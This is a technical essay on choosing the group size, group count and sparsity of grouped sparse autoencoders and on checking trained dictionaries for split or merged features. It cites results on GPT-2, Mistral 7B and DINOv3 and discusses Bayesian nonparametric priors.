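*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* treats the size of a dictionary as a problem of allocation. Suppose an SAE has N latents and gives $n_i$ of them to feature i. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is present and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature, the best SAE solves

$$\min \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

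For a feature that is simply present or absent, one latent removes all the loss it can. Additional latents then go to new features, most common first, and an SAE with twice as many latents finds twice as many features. But if the loss on a circular or spherical feature keeps falling as latents cover it more finely, giving a common feature of this kind its thousandth latent can reduce the loss more than giving a rare feature its first.

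The paper assumes that the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, α is 0.5, the most common feature has a loss of $n^{-\beta}$, and all the others are simply present or absent. When β is much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents finds only 3 million features.

When β = 0.05, the nth latent for the most common feature saves about $0.05\,n^{-1.05}$, in units of that feature's frequency, while the first latent for the jth feature saves $j^{-1.5}$. These savings are equal when j is about $7.4\,n^{0.7}$, so with 100 million latents to allocate, about 97 million go to the most common feature and just under 3 million to all the others.

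If every feature has a loss of $n^{-\beta}$, the number of features found, D, depends on which exponent is larger:

$$D \propto N \ \text{ if } \beta > \alpha, \qquad D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \ \text{ if } \beta < \alpha$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features.

The paper leaves open whether real SAEs behave this way. The slow gains on hollow spheres correspond to β ≈ 0.05, but the early plateau for vectors of varying length would remove the problem. The paper's estimate that α is 0.5 to 0.7 is doubtful. It is based on two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a published collection for Google's Gemma models, whose activity frequencies fall with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. But by the paper's definition the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless case. The directions of the latents also show little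 sign of massive duplication. In the Gemma SAEs, few latents pointed almost exactly the same way as their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE examined more closely, the neighbours of those few were never active.

Applied to groups, the argument favours choosing b before G. If b is large enough for a feature, one group removes all the removable loss, and another group is best used for a new feature. If b is too small, common features can keep taking up additional groups. But the model assumes that training finds the best allocation, which it often doesn't in the synthetic experiments.

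### Group counts in GPT-2 and DINOv3

Dalili and Mahdavi varied both numbers on GPT-2 with b = 6. The table gives mean family absorption (lower is better):

| Groups G | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.5% | 25.5% | 36.6% |
| 4,096 | 5.5% | 23.9% | 45.7% |
| 8,192 | 13.7% | 31.5% | 58.1% |

Quadrupling k adds between 31 and 44 percentage points, while quadrupling G adds between 6 and 22. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 groups makes no clear difference at k = 10 or k = 20. First-letter absorption shows no consistent trend with G.

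The smallest dictionary would be the best choice if absorption were the only concern. But a larger one is better for identifying a family's members, at least when the classifier sees only the single best group for each family. At k = 20, accuracy rose from 78.2% with 2,048 groups to 86.2% with 4,096. With more groups, a family may be less likely to share its group with something else. The paper doesn't report this test for 8,192 groups.

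In the same test, accuracy was highest at intermediate values of k. With 2,048 groups, it was 69.2% at k = 5, 77.7% at k = 10, 78.2% at k = 20 and 68.0% at k = 40. The next-token score kept improving as k increased, from 95.8% to 99.3%. Choosing k by reconstruction would therefore have led to k = 40, where single groups were least informative.

On DINOv3, *Guided Group Featurizers* compares 1,024 and 4,096 groups trained without labels, with b = 3 and k = 16. Quadrupling the number of groups raised the variance explained only from 65.2% to 65.4%. With more groups, one group reproduced slightly less of an object's contrast with its surroundings, 20.4% compared with 21.3%. This share rose for 30 kinds of object and fell for 45.

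This is weak evidence against large dictionaries, because it comes from one training run on 2,000 images. The images provide 392,000 patches, so with 4,096 groups the average group is active on only about 1,500 patches, compared with 6,100 when there are 1,024 groups. The additional groups may have had too few examples to learn from.

The paper's comparison of k averages three runs. Starting from groups of five with k = 16, the researchers either raised k to 24 or widened the groups to eight, then trained all versions for equally long. These are the results without object labels:

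| Setting | Active coordinates | Variance explained | Object contrast in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 5, k = 16 | 80 | 68.1% | 22.4% |
| b = 5, k = 24 | 120 | 71.8% | 21.3% |
| b = 8, k = 16 | 128 | 70.3% | 22.5% |

More active groups gave better reconstruction but left less of each object in a single group. Dictionaries trained with labels showed the same pattern. The differences in the last column are small, but like the GPT-2 results, they suggest that k should be no larger than necessary.

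### Setting k first, then G

Limiting compute is another reason to settle k first. The encoder computes a code for every group, while the decoder adds up only the active ones. In a dictionary with 4,096 groups of six and k = 20, the encoder computes 24,576 coordinates and the decoder uses 120. Changing k hardly affects the compute needed for a training run, but doubling G roughly doubles it. A researcher can therefore try several values of k on a small dictionary before training a large one. The GPT-2 results suggest that the choice carries over to larger dictionaries, since k = 10 gave the lowest family absorption of the three values at every group count.

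A reasonable starting point is the smallest k that gives accurate enough reconstructions for the intended task. Evidence from GPT-2 and DINOv3 supports keeping k low, although it covers only one layer of each model. The more specific rule that k should equal the number of features present is based on synthetic data, where that number is known and the same for every sample. In real inputs, the number probably varies. In their dictionary for Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the strongest groups across a whole batch of tokens during training, which fixes only the average k and lets complicated tokens use more groups than simple ones.

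With k and b fixed, the next step is to double G repeatedly while checking what the new groups do. Each doubling halves the share of inputs on which the average group is active and, under a fixed compute budget, reduces the number of activations the dictionary can train on. This reduction is smaller for large language models, because producing the activations takes much longer than training the dictionary. On Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that it took about 25 times as long. If training time grows in proportion to G, quadrupling the number of groups would add only about 12% to the total time. Storing the activations and reusing them for every setting saves more time than keeping the dictionary small.

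Reconstruction error can't show when to stop adding groups. It is more useful to check whether single groups become better at identifying the members of known families, as they did in GPT-2 between 2,048 and 4,096 groups, and whether known features start to need more groups each. If the weekday circle takes one group at 4,096 and two at 8,192, at least some of the new capacity is being used to split known features. Jerpelea and Ananthram have counted groups per feature only on synthetic data, where they know each feature's true contribution. In a language model, the part of the activation that lies in a known circle's plane would have to be used in place of the true contribution.

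The synthetic sweeps suggest that if features are already splitting, a smaller G is unlikely to fix it. Lowering k, learning the encoder separately from the decoder, and using Tournament Top-K all look more promising, though the evidence that the last two reduce splitting comes entirely from synthetic data.

It is worth trying nearby values of k and b again at the final G. In GPT-2, the penalty for a high k was largest in the largest dictionary, and in DINOv3 the best b fell as G grew.

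## Nonparametric priors that infer both numbers

Choosing the number of features and their dimensions by comparison means training many dictionaries. A Bayesian model instead treats both as unknowns. It gives every possible value a prior probability, which the data then raise or lower. Statisticians call the prior nonparametric when it sets no upper limit on the number of features, so that the number can grow with the data.

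Bayesian inference does not automatically favor larger models, whereas selecting by reconstruction error can. It scores a model by its average fit over all possible parameter settings, while ordinary training looks only for the best setting. Ghahramani and Beal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, point out that a more flexible model can produce a wider range of data sets, which puts it at a disadvantage unless the extra flexibility clearly improves the fit.

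### The Indian buffet process

The Indian buffet process is a prior for the number of features. Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011), in *The Indian Buffet Process*, describe it as a distribution over tables of zeros and ones, with one row per input and an unlimited number of columns, one per feature. A one means that the feature is active on that input. The name comes from a picture in which inputs are customers and features are dishes. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, give the steps:

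1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α.
2. Customer i takes each dish that earlier customers have tried with probability m/i, where m is the number of them who took it.
3. Customer i then tries some new dishes, a Poisson number with mean α/i.

The concentration α is the only setting. After N inputs, the total number of features has a Poisson distribution with mean

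$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With α = 10 and a million inputs, the sum in brackets is 14.4, so the expected total is about 144 features. Nine million more inputs would add only about 23. The prior therefore limits growth, and 144 is far below the thousands of groups in current dictionaries.

Raising α doesn't solve this, because α is also the average number of features active on one input. An expected total of 4,096 features would need α ≈ 285, so an average of about 285 features would be active on each input. Ghahramani and colleagues add a second parameter, β, which makes new features more or less common while keeping the average per input at α. With α = 10 and β = 40, the expected total after a million inputs is about 4,060. But choosing β then amounts to choosing a likely value of G.

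The data can still override the prior. When the expected total is 144, a total of 4,096 has a prior probability of about 1 in 2^14,000. Over a million inputs, that is a penalty of only 0.014 bits per input, which a slightly better fit could offset. With this much data, the assumptions about how features combine matter more than the prior on their number.

The prior also makes k, the number of active features per input, follow a Poisson distribution. With α = 10, about 98% of inputs have between 4 and 17 active features. *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (2015) allows any distribution for k, which would include the fixed k of top-k selection. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (2022) instead makes the distribution of the total number of features converge as the data grow. In the usual versions, the expected total keeps rising, which can create unnecessary features if the true number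 is finite.

### The beta process and dictionary learning

*A New Class of Time Dependent Latent Factor Models with Applications* (2019) describes how to construct the same prior from the beta process. The model first draws an infinite list of features, each with its own probability of being active. It then uses these probabilities to switch each feature on or off independently for every input. Averaging over the unknown probabilities gives the Indian buffet process.

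A computer can approximate the endless list with K candidates whose probabilities come from a Beta(α/K, 1) distribution. With α = 10 and K = 10,000, about ten candidates are active on each input, and most of the 10,000 are still unused after a million inputs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues use a truncated prior of this kind in *Nonparametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Analysis of Noisy and Incomplete Images* to infer a dictionary for restoring damaged images.

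The approach extends to groups. Ghahramani and colleagues multiply the table of zeros and ones by a second table of feature values. In a grouped dictionary, the first table would show which groups are active, and each entry in the second would be a code with b coordinates. Unlike independent subspace analysis, the model can have more features than the activation has dimensions.

Ghahramani and colleagues fit the table with Gibbs sampling, which redraws one entry at a time from its probability given the data and all the other entries. The sampler also proposes new features. They tested it on 100 noisy images of 6 × 6 pixels, each the sum of a subset of four shapes. Starting from one feature, the sampler settled after about 100 passes, and its four most common features matched the four shapes.

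### Automatic relevance determination

The buffet process leaves open how many dimensions a feature has. Automatic relevance determination (ARD) estimates this by starting with too many directions and switching off those the data don't support. Bishop, in *Bayesian PCA*, applies it to a probabilistic form of principal component analysis, which generates each activation as follows:

1. Draw the coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_q$ independently from a standard normal distribution.
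2. Multiply each coordinate by its direction $w_j$, and add the results to a mean.
3. Add noise with variance σ² in every dimension.

Each direction has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with its own precision $\nu_j$ (one divided by the variance). The algorithm begins with q = d − 1 and alternates between refitting the directions and setting

$$\nu_j = \frac{d}{\lVert w_j \rVert^2}$$

A direction with a small norm gets a high precision, which shrinks it further in the next iteration. It shrinks to zero unless the data support it strongly enough. The nuclear-norm penalty also removes weak directions, but the user has to choose its strength, whereas ARD adjusts the strength for each direction during fitting.

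Bishop tested this on 300 points in ten dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in three directions and 0.5 in the other seven. The method kept exactly three. Working through the update for a single direction, with the noise level held fixed, shows where the cut-off lies. If the variance along the direction is c times the noise variance (c > 1), the direction can survive only if

$$\frac{(c-1)^2}{4c} \ge \frac{d}{N}$$

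In Bishop's test, this requires c to be at least 1.44. The three wide directions have c = 4, and the others have about 1. For a 768-dimensional activation, the cut-off is 4.9 with 1,000 inputs but only 1.06 with a million. ARD therefore tests whether a direction stands out from the noise, which becomes easier with more data. The result is little evidence of whether the direction matters to the network. Bishop expects the estimate to approach d − 1 as N grows. With enough text, ARD would probably give the weekdays six dimensions, even if two were enough for the task.

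ARD may remove few dimensions from real data. Bishop fitted a mixture of six components to 8 × 8 images of the handwritten digits 2, 3 and 4, giving each component its own ARD prior. The components kept between 54 and 63 of a possible 63 dimensions.

### Inferring both numbers in one mixture

Bishop still had to try different numbers of components. Ghahramani and Beal infer this number too, using a mixture of factor analysers, which generates an input in three steps:

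1. Pick one component at random.
2. Draw a few Gaussian coordinates, multiply them by that component's directions, and add its mean.
3. Add noise, with a separate variance for each dimension.

Every component has an ARD prior on its directions. The algorithm uses variational inference, which maximises a lower bound on the model's average fit. Components that the data no longer support drop out. Occasionally, the algorithm splits a component in two and keeps the split only if the bound recovers.

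On 300 points from each of six Gaussians in ten dimensions, it found all six and their correct dimensions (7, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1). It gave the same answer with 64 points per Gaussian. With 32, it still found six but estimated the two largest at 6 and 3 dimensions. With 16, it found only three components, some of which covered several of the true ones. A rare feature could be merged into a larger component in the same way.

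The algorithm makes a different kind of error on a curve. On 800 points along a shrinking spiral, it always found 12 to 14 Gaussians, whether it started with none or with 200. These Gaussians are a reasonable description of where the points lie, but counting each one as a feature splits a single curve into at least a dozen pieces.

A Dirichlet process needs no fixed pool of components. Each new input joins an existing component with probability proportional to the number of inputs already there, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a concentration parameter α. With α = 10, the prior gives an expected 116 components after a million inputs. *Compressive Sensing on Manifolds Using a Nonparametric Mixture of Factor Analyzers* (Chen, Silva and colleagues, 2010) combines this process with a beta-Bernoulli prior, which switches candidate directions on or off within each component.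 The number left on is the component's dimension, so the data determine both the number of components and the dimension of each.

### The price of an active group

Fel and colleagues derive the cost of an active group from a simpler prior, which statisticians call spike-and-slab. The spike is the probability 1 − π that a group's code is exactly zero, and the slab is the even spread of active codes over a ball of radius R. The cost rises with the volume of that ball:

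$$\lambda = \sigma^2 \log\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\right)$$

With π = 0.01, the first factor in the logarithm is 99. The volume is 2R for one dimension, πR² for two (here π is the circle constant) and 4πR³/3 for three. The table gives the logarithm for two values of R. It also gives the shortest code worth activating when σ = 0.5 and R = 3, which is √(2λ), since activating a group lowers half the squared error by half its squared code length:

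| b | Logarithm, R = 3 | Shortest active code | Logarithm, R = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 1.79 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.99 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 2.16 | 2.4 |

Each extra dimension raises the cost at R = 3 but lowers it in the last column, which describes the same activations in units ten times as large. The formula depends on the units of R because it compares a probability (for zero) with a density (for every other code).

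Averaging over all codes, instead of taking only the most probable one, removes this dependence. The volume is then divided by (2πσ²)^(b/2), which is roughly the volume within which noise leaves the code uncertain. If R is ten times σ, the logarithm is 6.7, 8.5 and 10.2 for one, two and three dimensions, in any units.

Fel and colleagues note that other slabs lead to familiar penalties, with a Gaussian slab penalizing the squared length of active codes and a Laplace prior on code length giving the group lasso. They fix π and b in advance and use the prior to justify the form of their dictionaries. Replacing the shared π with a separate probability for each group, drawn from a beta process, would let the data influence how many groups are used.

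### Counting too many components

A Dirichlet process mixture can get the number of components wrong even when the data come from a finite mixture. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that its estimate does not converge to the true number as data accumulate. The result covers many kinds of component, including multivariate Gaussians. They give the simplest case in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013). All the data come from one normal distribution, and the model's components have the correct shape and variance, yet the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to zero.

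This is partly because there are n ways to put one of n inputs in a cluster of its own. Each has α/(n − 1) times the prior probability of keeping all the inputs together, so in total they have about α times that probability, however large n is. Separating one typical input hardly changes the fit, so more data can't rule out these small extra clusters.

Some Bayesian estimates do converge to the true number of components. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) cites an older proof of this for mixtures with an explicit prior on a finite number of components, under conditions that Gaussian mixtures satisfy. But both this proof and the inconsistency result assume that the data come from such a mixture. The points on the spiral don't, so they have no true number of Gaussians.

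### A mixture is not a sum

A more basic problem for network activations is that a mixture explains each input with one component, whereas the grouped model adds up several. *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) distinguishes mixture models from latent factor models, such as the Indian buffet process, in the same way.

In the synthetic data that Fel and colleagues use, each input is the sum of four features out of 128, which allows 10.7 million combinations. An exact mixture would need a component for each combination, with as many dimensions as its four features have together, about seven on average. A perfect estimate of the mixture would therefore give 10.7 million groups, although 128 groups of at most three dimensions would be enough.

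In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) apply mixtures of factor analysers to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They set the number of components (1,000, 8,000 or 32,000) and the dimension of each subspace (ten) by hand, and fit the remaining parameters by gradient descent on 100 million activations. Each activation's position is a component's centre plus an offset within that component's subspace.

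Fel and colleagues tested this method on their synthetic sums. The best-matching component reproduced only 38% of a feature's variation on average. The method assigns weights to several components, but these add up to one and represent uncertainty about which single component produced the input. Averaging two candidates with these weights can't reproduce their sum.

The learned subspaces were much better than the score of 0.38 suggests. When Fel and colleagues chose several of the best-fitting subspaces for each input and fitted their contributions jointly, the score rose to 0.88. They call this additive decoding a heuristic because it drops the assumption under which the model learned its subspaces.

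The synthetic data are additive by construction, and real activations may suit a mixture better. In Shafran and colleagues' table, the largest mixtures had lower reconstruction error than published SAEs in two of the four layers tested, although they write that the SAEs were better throughout. Steering a model towards a component's centre also worked better than steering with SAE latents in most settings.

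Still, the number of components is a poor guide to G. Shafran and colleagues examined the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 components. At least one neighbour shared the component's theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. One cluster of components, for example, covers emotions, with narrower topics such as happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues also found that adding components did not consistently improve steering, and they suggest that it may mostly split broad concepts further.

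Their results also give little support for one common dimension. On a test about the attributes of cities, centres alone did as well as centres and directions together. On a multiple-choice test with Gemma, removing the directions cut accuracy from 80% to 39%.

### Inference at dictionary scale

A model could avoid the mixture assumption by combining the buffet process with ARD. It would draw a probability for each group, switch groups on or off, draw a code for each active group, and add up the active groups' contributions. ARD priors on the directions would determine each group's dimension. Fel and colleagues describe an additive, probabilistic version of factor analysis as promising but leave it to future work.

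The obstacle is computation. With 100 million activations and 4,096 groups, one pass of Gibbs sampling would visit about 410 billion entries, compared with about 400 in the test on small images. Each visit depends on the current state of the other entries, whereas an SAE's encoder computes all its coefficients in one step. Variational inference is faster, but Ghahramani and Beal tested theirs on at most 1,800 points. Shafran and colleagues show that a large mixture can be practical to train, but they fix both numbers instead of inferring them.

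ARD is already computationally feasible on a single group, and it could replace the fixed variance cut-off when trimming an oversized group after training. The estimated dimension depends on the number of inputs, N, so the estimate is worth repeating on a tenth of them. If the dimension drops from nine to four, the amount of data is determining much of the result.

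## Checking a trained dictionary for split and merged features

Reconstruction error does not show whether a trained dictionary has split or merged features, so other checks are needed. Finding splits requires comparing groups with one another, and finding merges requires looking inside each group. Testing how useful the groups are can then show how much either fault matters.

### Overlap between groups

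The simplest check for splitting compares the subspaces of every pair of groups. If two groups represent the same feature in the same directions, the largest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is close to 1. When Dalili and Mahdavi compared the 500 most active groups in GPT-2, the median largest cosine was 0.131, and 0.16% of pairs, about 200, exceeded 0.5. They counted only the directions that hold 90% of the variance in each group's contributions, so unused dimensions didn't affect the result.

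The median is about what chance would give, since two random subspaces of four to six dimensions in a 768-dimensional space have a largest cosine of roughly 0.11 to 0.15. Only the pairs with unusually high values can reveal duplicates, and their share is hard to interpret because the 200 pairs in GPT-2 could involve anywhere from 21 to 400 of the 500 groups. Recording each group's largest overlap with any other group would show how many groups have a near-duplicate.

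Two groups can have a high largest cosine because they share a single direction, so a high value doesn't prove that they are duplicates. Two groups of six directions that share one and differ in the other five have a largest cosine of 1, just as duplicates do. Comparing the remaining directions distinguishes such pairs from duplicates.

### Complementary halves and co-activation

An overlap test misses splits in which each group covers a different part of the feature's subspace. Suppose a feature fills four dimensions, and one group covers two of them while another covers the other two. The groups are perpendicular, so every cosine between them is zero, and the test rates them as more distinct than two unrelated groups. The 83 split pairs that Jerpelea and Ananthram followed through training ended up close to this arrangement. A very low cosine doesn't identify such pairs either, because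 unrelated groups in a large space are also nearly perpendicular.

Co-activation can help find split features. A pair's co-activation ratio is the share of inputs on which both groups are active, divided by the product of their separate shares. A ratio of 1 means the groups are active independently, and a higher ratio makes the pair a candidate for a split. But the signal may be weak, since Jerpelea and Ananthram's split pairs were active together only somewhat more often than chance. Distinct features, such as those for goals and referees, can also have a high ratio.

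The codes of the two groups provide stronger evidence. If one group holds the horizontal axis of a circle of radius 1 and the other holds the vertical axis, a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 means the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8. Two features that merely tend to occur together need not constrain each other's values this way. One way to test for such a constraint is to train a small nonlinear model to predict one group's code from the other's on inputs where both are active, then compare its accuracy with the result on shuffled pairs. Linear correlation isn't enough, because the two coordinates of an evenly covered circle are uncorrelated.

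This test applies Engels and colleagues' separability condition to a pair of groups. It can still count two distinct but dependent features, such as a city's country and continent, as one. It also needs many inputs on which both groups are active, and these are rare when k is small.

Groups can also split a feature by region, with each group covering a different arc of the same circle. These groups have high overlap but are rarely active together, so checking co-activation alone would miss them.

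### Stability across training runs

A split that is an accident of training may not recur in another run. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten dictionaries on the same synthetic data, changing only the random seed. A single group almost always recovered each straight line, sphere, helix and torus well, while recovery of the other shapes varied between runs. The pattern was much the same when some features tended to occur together.

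They also compared two of the runs by correlating when their groups were active. Most groups in one run had a clear counterpart in the other, but the match was weaker for groups whose features were prone to splitting. This comparison doesn't require knowing the true features, so researchers can also use it on a real model.

Two runs are enough to estimate roughly how much of the dictionary is stable, but not to rule out a split or merge in a particular group. For example, if a feature splits in 30% of runs, the chance that it splits in some runs but not others is 42% with two runs, 63% with three and 83% with five.

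Some faults recur across training runs. A feature may split in every run if b is too small for it, and two features that nearly always occur together may share a group every time.

### Looking for merged features inside a group

A group's effective rank is weak evidence about merging, because three unrelated one-dimensional features can have the same rank as one three-dimensional feature. A higher rank also doesn't necessarily mean that a group is worse. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* compares groups of 12 trained on photographs with and without object labels. The groups selected for each kind of object had an average entropy-based effective rank of 6.3 with labels and 5.0 without. In a separate experiment, reviewers judged that groups trained with labels had more coherent meanings. Rank is therefore more useful for deciding how far to trim a group than for deciding whether it holds one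 feature.

The irreducibility tests look for parts of a group's codes that are independent or never occur together. With a group of six, it helps to cluster the codes by direction first and measure the dimension of each cluster. Three unrelated features merged into one group might appear as three clusters, each along its own line. But the seven weekdays could also appear as seven such clusters if, as Gupta and colleagues argue, they are separate states, so an analyst can't determine from geometry alone which clusters belong together.

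The remaining check is whether the group's members share a meaning, which is partly a matter of judgement. Group 1711 in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary is active on names of sports, championships and awards, which form three clusters. Its automated label, "titles and awards related to sports and competitions", leaves out the sports themselves. A shared theme doesn't make the three clusters one feature. *Negative Results on Group SAEs* raises the same difficulty, since latents with related meanings may be parts of a multi-dimensional feature or just correlated one-dimensional features.

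### Group 1473

Group 1473 in the same GPT-2 dictionary is a harder case. Days, months, years and seasons occupy separate regions within the group, but Dalili and Mahdavi treat it as a single temporal concept.

A group that contains both weekdays and years can reasonably be read as one feature, because all its members fit a single description, which is that they indicate when something happens. A group for colour would also have separate regions for red and blue, and it would not usually be called merged. A word is rarely both a weekday and a year, but this does not prove that the group is merged. A word is rarely both Monday and Tuesday either, so a strict rule against mixtures could split up the weekdays too.

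The main evidence that group 1473 merges distinct features comes from Mistral 7B, where Dalili and Mahdavi found separate groups for weekdays and months. Removing the month group's subspace from an activation lowered the model's rate of repeating a weekday only from 90.0% to 88.9%, and removing the weekday group's subspace lowered the rate for months only from 86.1% to 84.7%. Weekdays and months can therefore be separated in at least that model, and an analyst who wants to change one without the other needs them in separate groups. Seasons may belong with months, since Engels and colleagues found "winter" between December and January on Mistral's circle of months. If so, group 1473 merges three features, not four.

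The plots of group 1473 are inconclusive. For the plot that separates the four categories, Dalili and Mahdavi rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before running a principal component analysis, so the result depends on the group's arbitrary axes. A second plot shows the months in a circle, but they made it by fitting a linear map from the average code for each month to evenly spaced points on a circle. With 12 months and six coordinates, this fit would explain about 55% of the variation on average even if the codes were random. The seasons in this plot are averages of the months, so their positions don't show how the group responds to words such as "summer".

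The five contexts with the highest activity all contain a weekday, mostly in news reports. Their code lengths are 14.5 to 14.9, whereas the plot of the four categories includes codes as short as 0.1. Someone who read only the top five contexts would probably call this a weekday group and miss the months, years and seasons.

Whether to raise or lower b depends on whether time is one feature or several. In GPT-2, it took ten dimensions to capture 90% of the variance in the temporal components reconstructed by an ordinary SAE. If time is one feature, a group of six is too small. If weekdays, months and years are separate features, a group of six is large enough to merge parts of them, and a smaller b might keep them apart.

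Merging seems the better description, though the Mistral evidence comes from a different model with a different b and k. A direct test would remove only the weekday directions within group 1473 and check whether GPT-2 still handles months and years normally. Retraining the dictionary with b = 2 or 4 would show whether the categories move into separate groups.

### Predicting the member of a family

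A group that holds a whole family should identify the member as well as the family. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on GPT-2. A classifier using the six coordinates of a single group averaged 86.2% accuracy across ten families, compared with 68.9% when using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE.

The limit of six coordinates puts an SAE at a disadvantage if it has a separate latent for each member, because six latents can't cover all 12 months. With up to 24 coordinates, the gap narrowed to 8.1 percentage points (94.8% against 86.7%). The SAE also contains the information, but spreads it over more units.

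High accuracy from one group is good evidence that the group contains most of what distinguishes the members, but it isn't evidence against merging, because the group may also hold other features. The selection rule allows this because it only requires a group to be active on at least half of the family's examples and to have at least 20% of its activity in the test fall on that family, so up to 80% can fall on something else.

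### Removing a group

A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so the next step is to remove the group and measure the effect. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and measured the total probability of all weekday names as the next word. At the word "Monday", they deleted the part of the activation in the weekday group's eight-dimensional subspace. The probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%, and in the same test on months it fell from 86.1% to 40.9%.

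Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace left the weekday probability at 90.0%, and subtracting a random vector as long as the deleted part left it at 89.7%. The drop caused by the deletion therefore depends on the group's subspace, not just on the size of the change. In prompts with an unrelated noun instead of a weekday, adding the group's average weekday contribution raised the probability from 5.0% to 52.0%, and to 80.1% at twice the strength.

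Since the probability is about 5% when no weekday appears, removing the group eliminates roughly half of the weekday's effect. The rest may come from other groups or from information that earlier layers have already copied to later words. Removing only the group that was next best at detecting weekdays lowered the probability just to 88.1%. Removing both groups would be a better test for splitting, because either may compensate for the loss of the other. The current test also counts any weekday as a success, so it doesn't show that the first group determines which day the model predicts.

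The number of groups an intervention needs is another measure of splitting. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes an automated search for the fewest features that redirect a robot from one object to another. Editing the word for the object took an average of 2.2 groups or 3.5 SAE latents, and editing image patches took 20.4 groups or 36.3 latents. Groups gave the analyst fewer units to inspect but did not make the edits smaller, because each group had three coordinates. The image edits used about 61 coordinates with groups and only 36 with latents.

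### Descriptions and coherence reviews

Dalili and Mahdavi tested automated descriptions of groups and SAE latents, and the groups scored slightly lower. The difference could be due to merged features or to the range of related values that a coherent group covers. The test uses only the strength of a group's contribution and ignores the code's position in the subspace, so if a group represents days of the week, distinguishing Monday from Friday doesn't raise its score. Describing each region of the group separately would be fairer, and would also show whether the regions have anything in common.

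*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* tests shared meaning more directly. For each group, the researchers took the six images with the strongest responses, marked the patches responsible and divided the images into three pairs. Three separate sessions of a GPT model judged whether the marked parts of each pair had a specific meaning in common, without knowing which method had produced the group. The majority decided. A smaller Gemini model repeated the review once. The table gives the share of pairs judged coherent, averaged over seven training runs:

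| Training method | GPT majority | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 59.9% | 43.4% |
| With object losses only | 67.9% | 51.6% |
| Full object guidance | 93.4% | 79.4% |

Both models rank the methods in the same order, but the scores depend heavily on which model does the reviewing. No people took part in the reviews. The dictionaries had only 75 groups, of which 32 were active on every patch, so merging was hard to avoid and the scores may not apply to dictionaries with thousands of groups. As group 1473 shows, the strongest examples can also leave out much of what a group contains.

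Full guidance starts some groups on the main directions of variation among patches that show each kind of object. It then adds losses that reward one group for reproducing the contrast between the object and its surroundings, and one for being active in the right place. The method that uses only object losses has the same losses, but with random starting directions and fixed weights. Since adjusting the weights during training added little in a separate test, the better starting directions probably account for most of the gain in coherence. This fits Jerpelea and Ananthram's finding that features settle into groups early in training and rarely move afterwards.

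Object labels also reduce dispersion, the spread of one object's information over several groups. With 1,024 groups, the best group reproduced 23.3% of an object's contrast when trained without labels and 42.5% with full label guidance. The best four groups together reproduced 44.9% and 52.1%, respectively. Removing the best group lowered the average precision of a linear object detector by 6.3 percentage points without labels and by 47.2 points with guidance, so a single guided group held more of the information the detector used.

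The benefit partly extends to objects whose labels the researchers withheld. In the dictionaries with 75 groups, a single group detected 66.1% of the images containing such an object, compared with 57.2% in dictionaries trained without any labels. The false-alarm rate was about 5% for both. But guidance reduces reconstruction accuracy. With 4,096 groups, it lowered the variance explained from 80.4% to 76.9%.

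### A worked run for a 768-dimensional layer

For a layer like the one Dalili and Mahdavi studied in GPT-2 Small, b = 6, G = 4,096 and k = 10 is a reasonable start, giving 24,576 directions and 60 active coordinates. Their dictionaries showed much less family absorption at k = 10 than at k = 20, though the next-token score was slightly lower (97.3% versus 98.5%, with 2,048 groups). For a vision model such as DINOv3, whose activations also have 768 dimensions, b = 3 is a better start.

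The numbers in this example are invented. Two training runs with different seeds produce 4,096 groups each, and 3,400 groups in the first run have a clear counterpart in the second. In the first run, the best weekday group identifies the day with 64% accuracy, and adding a second group raises this to 93%. The weekday feature has probably split between these two groups because, although the largest cosine between them is only 0.08, they are active together five times as often as expected by chance, and the code of one predicts the code of the other.

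A principal component analysis of the two groups' summed contributions on weekday tokens can test whether a small b caused the split. Suppose five dimensions hold 95% of the variance. One group of six has room for these, so b doesn't need to be larger. The second run supports this, because one of its groups identifies the day with 92% accuracy. Lowering k or using Tournament Top-K would be better than raising b. If the sums had needed nine dimensions, b = 6 would have been too small.

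Another group is active on French text, mentions of dogs and legal citations, and its codes lie along three lines. One such group doesn't justify retraining the dictionary. The problem's frequency can be estimated by inspecting 50 groups chosen at random, since the most active groups may not be typical. Finding unrelated features in 12 of them would justify retraining with b = 4 and G = 6,144, which keeps the total at 24,576 directions and leaves less room for merging. Keeping k at 10 makes the comparison easier, because any change in the results won't come from having more active groups.

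The new dictionary needs the same checks, since a smaller b may split features that used to fit in one group. The table lists what to change for each result:

| Reading | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token score is too low for the task | Too few active groups | Raise k |
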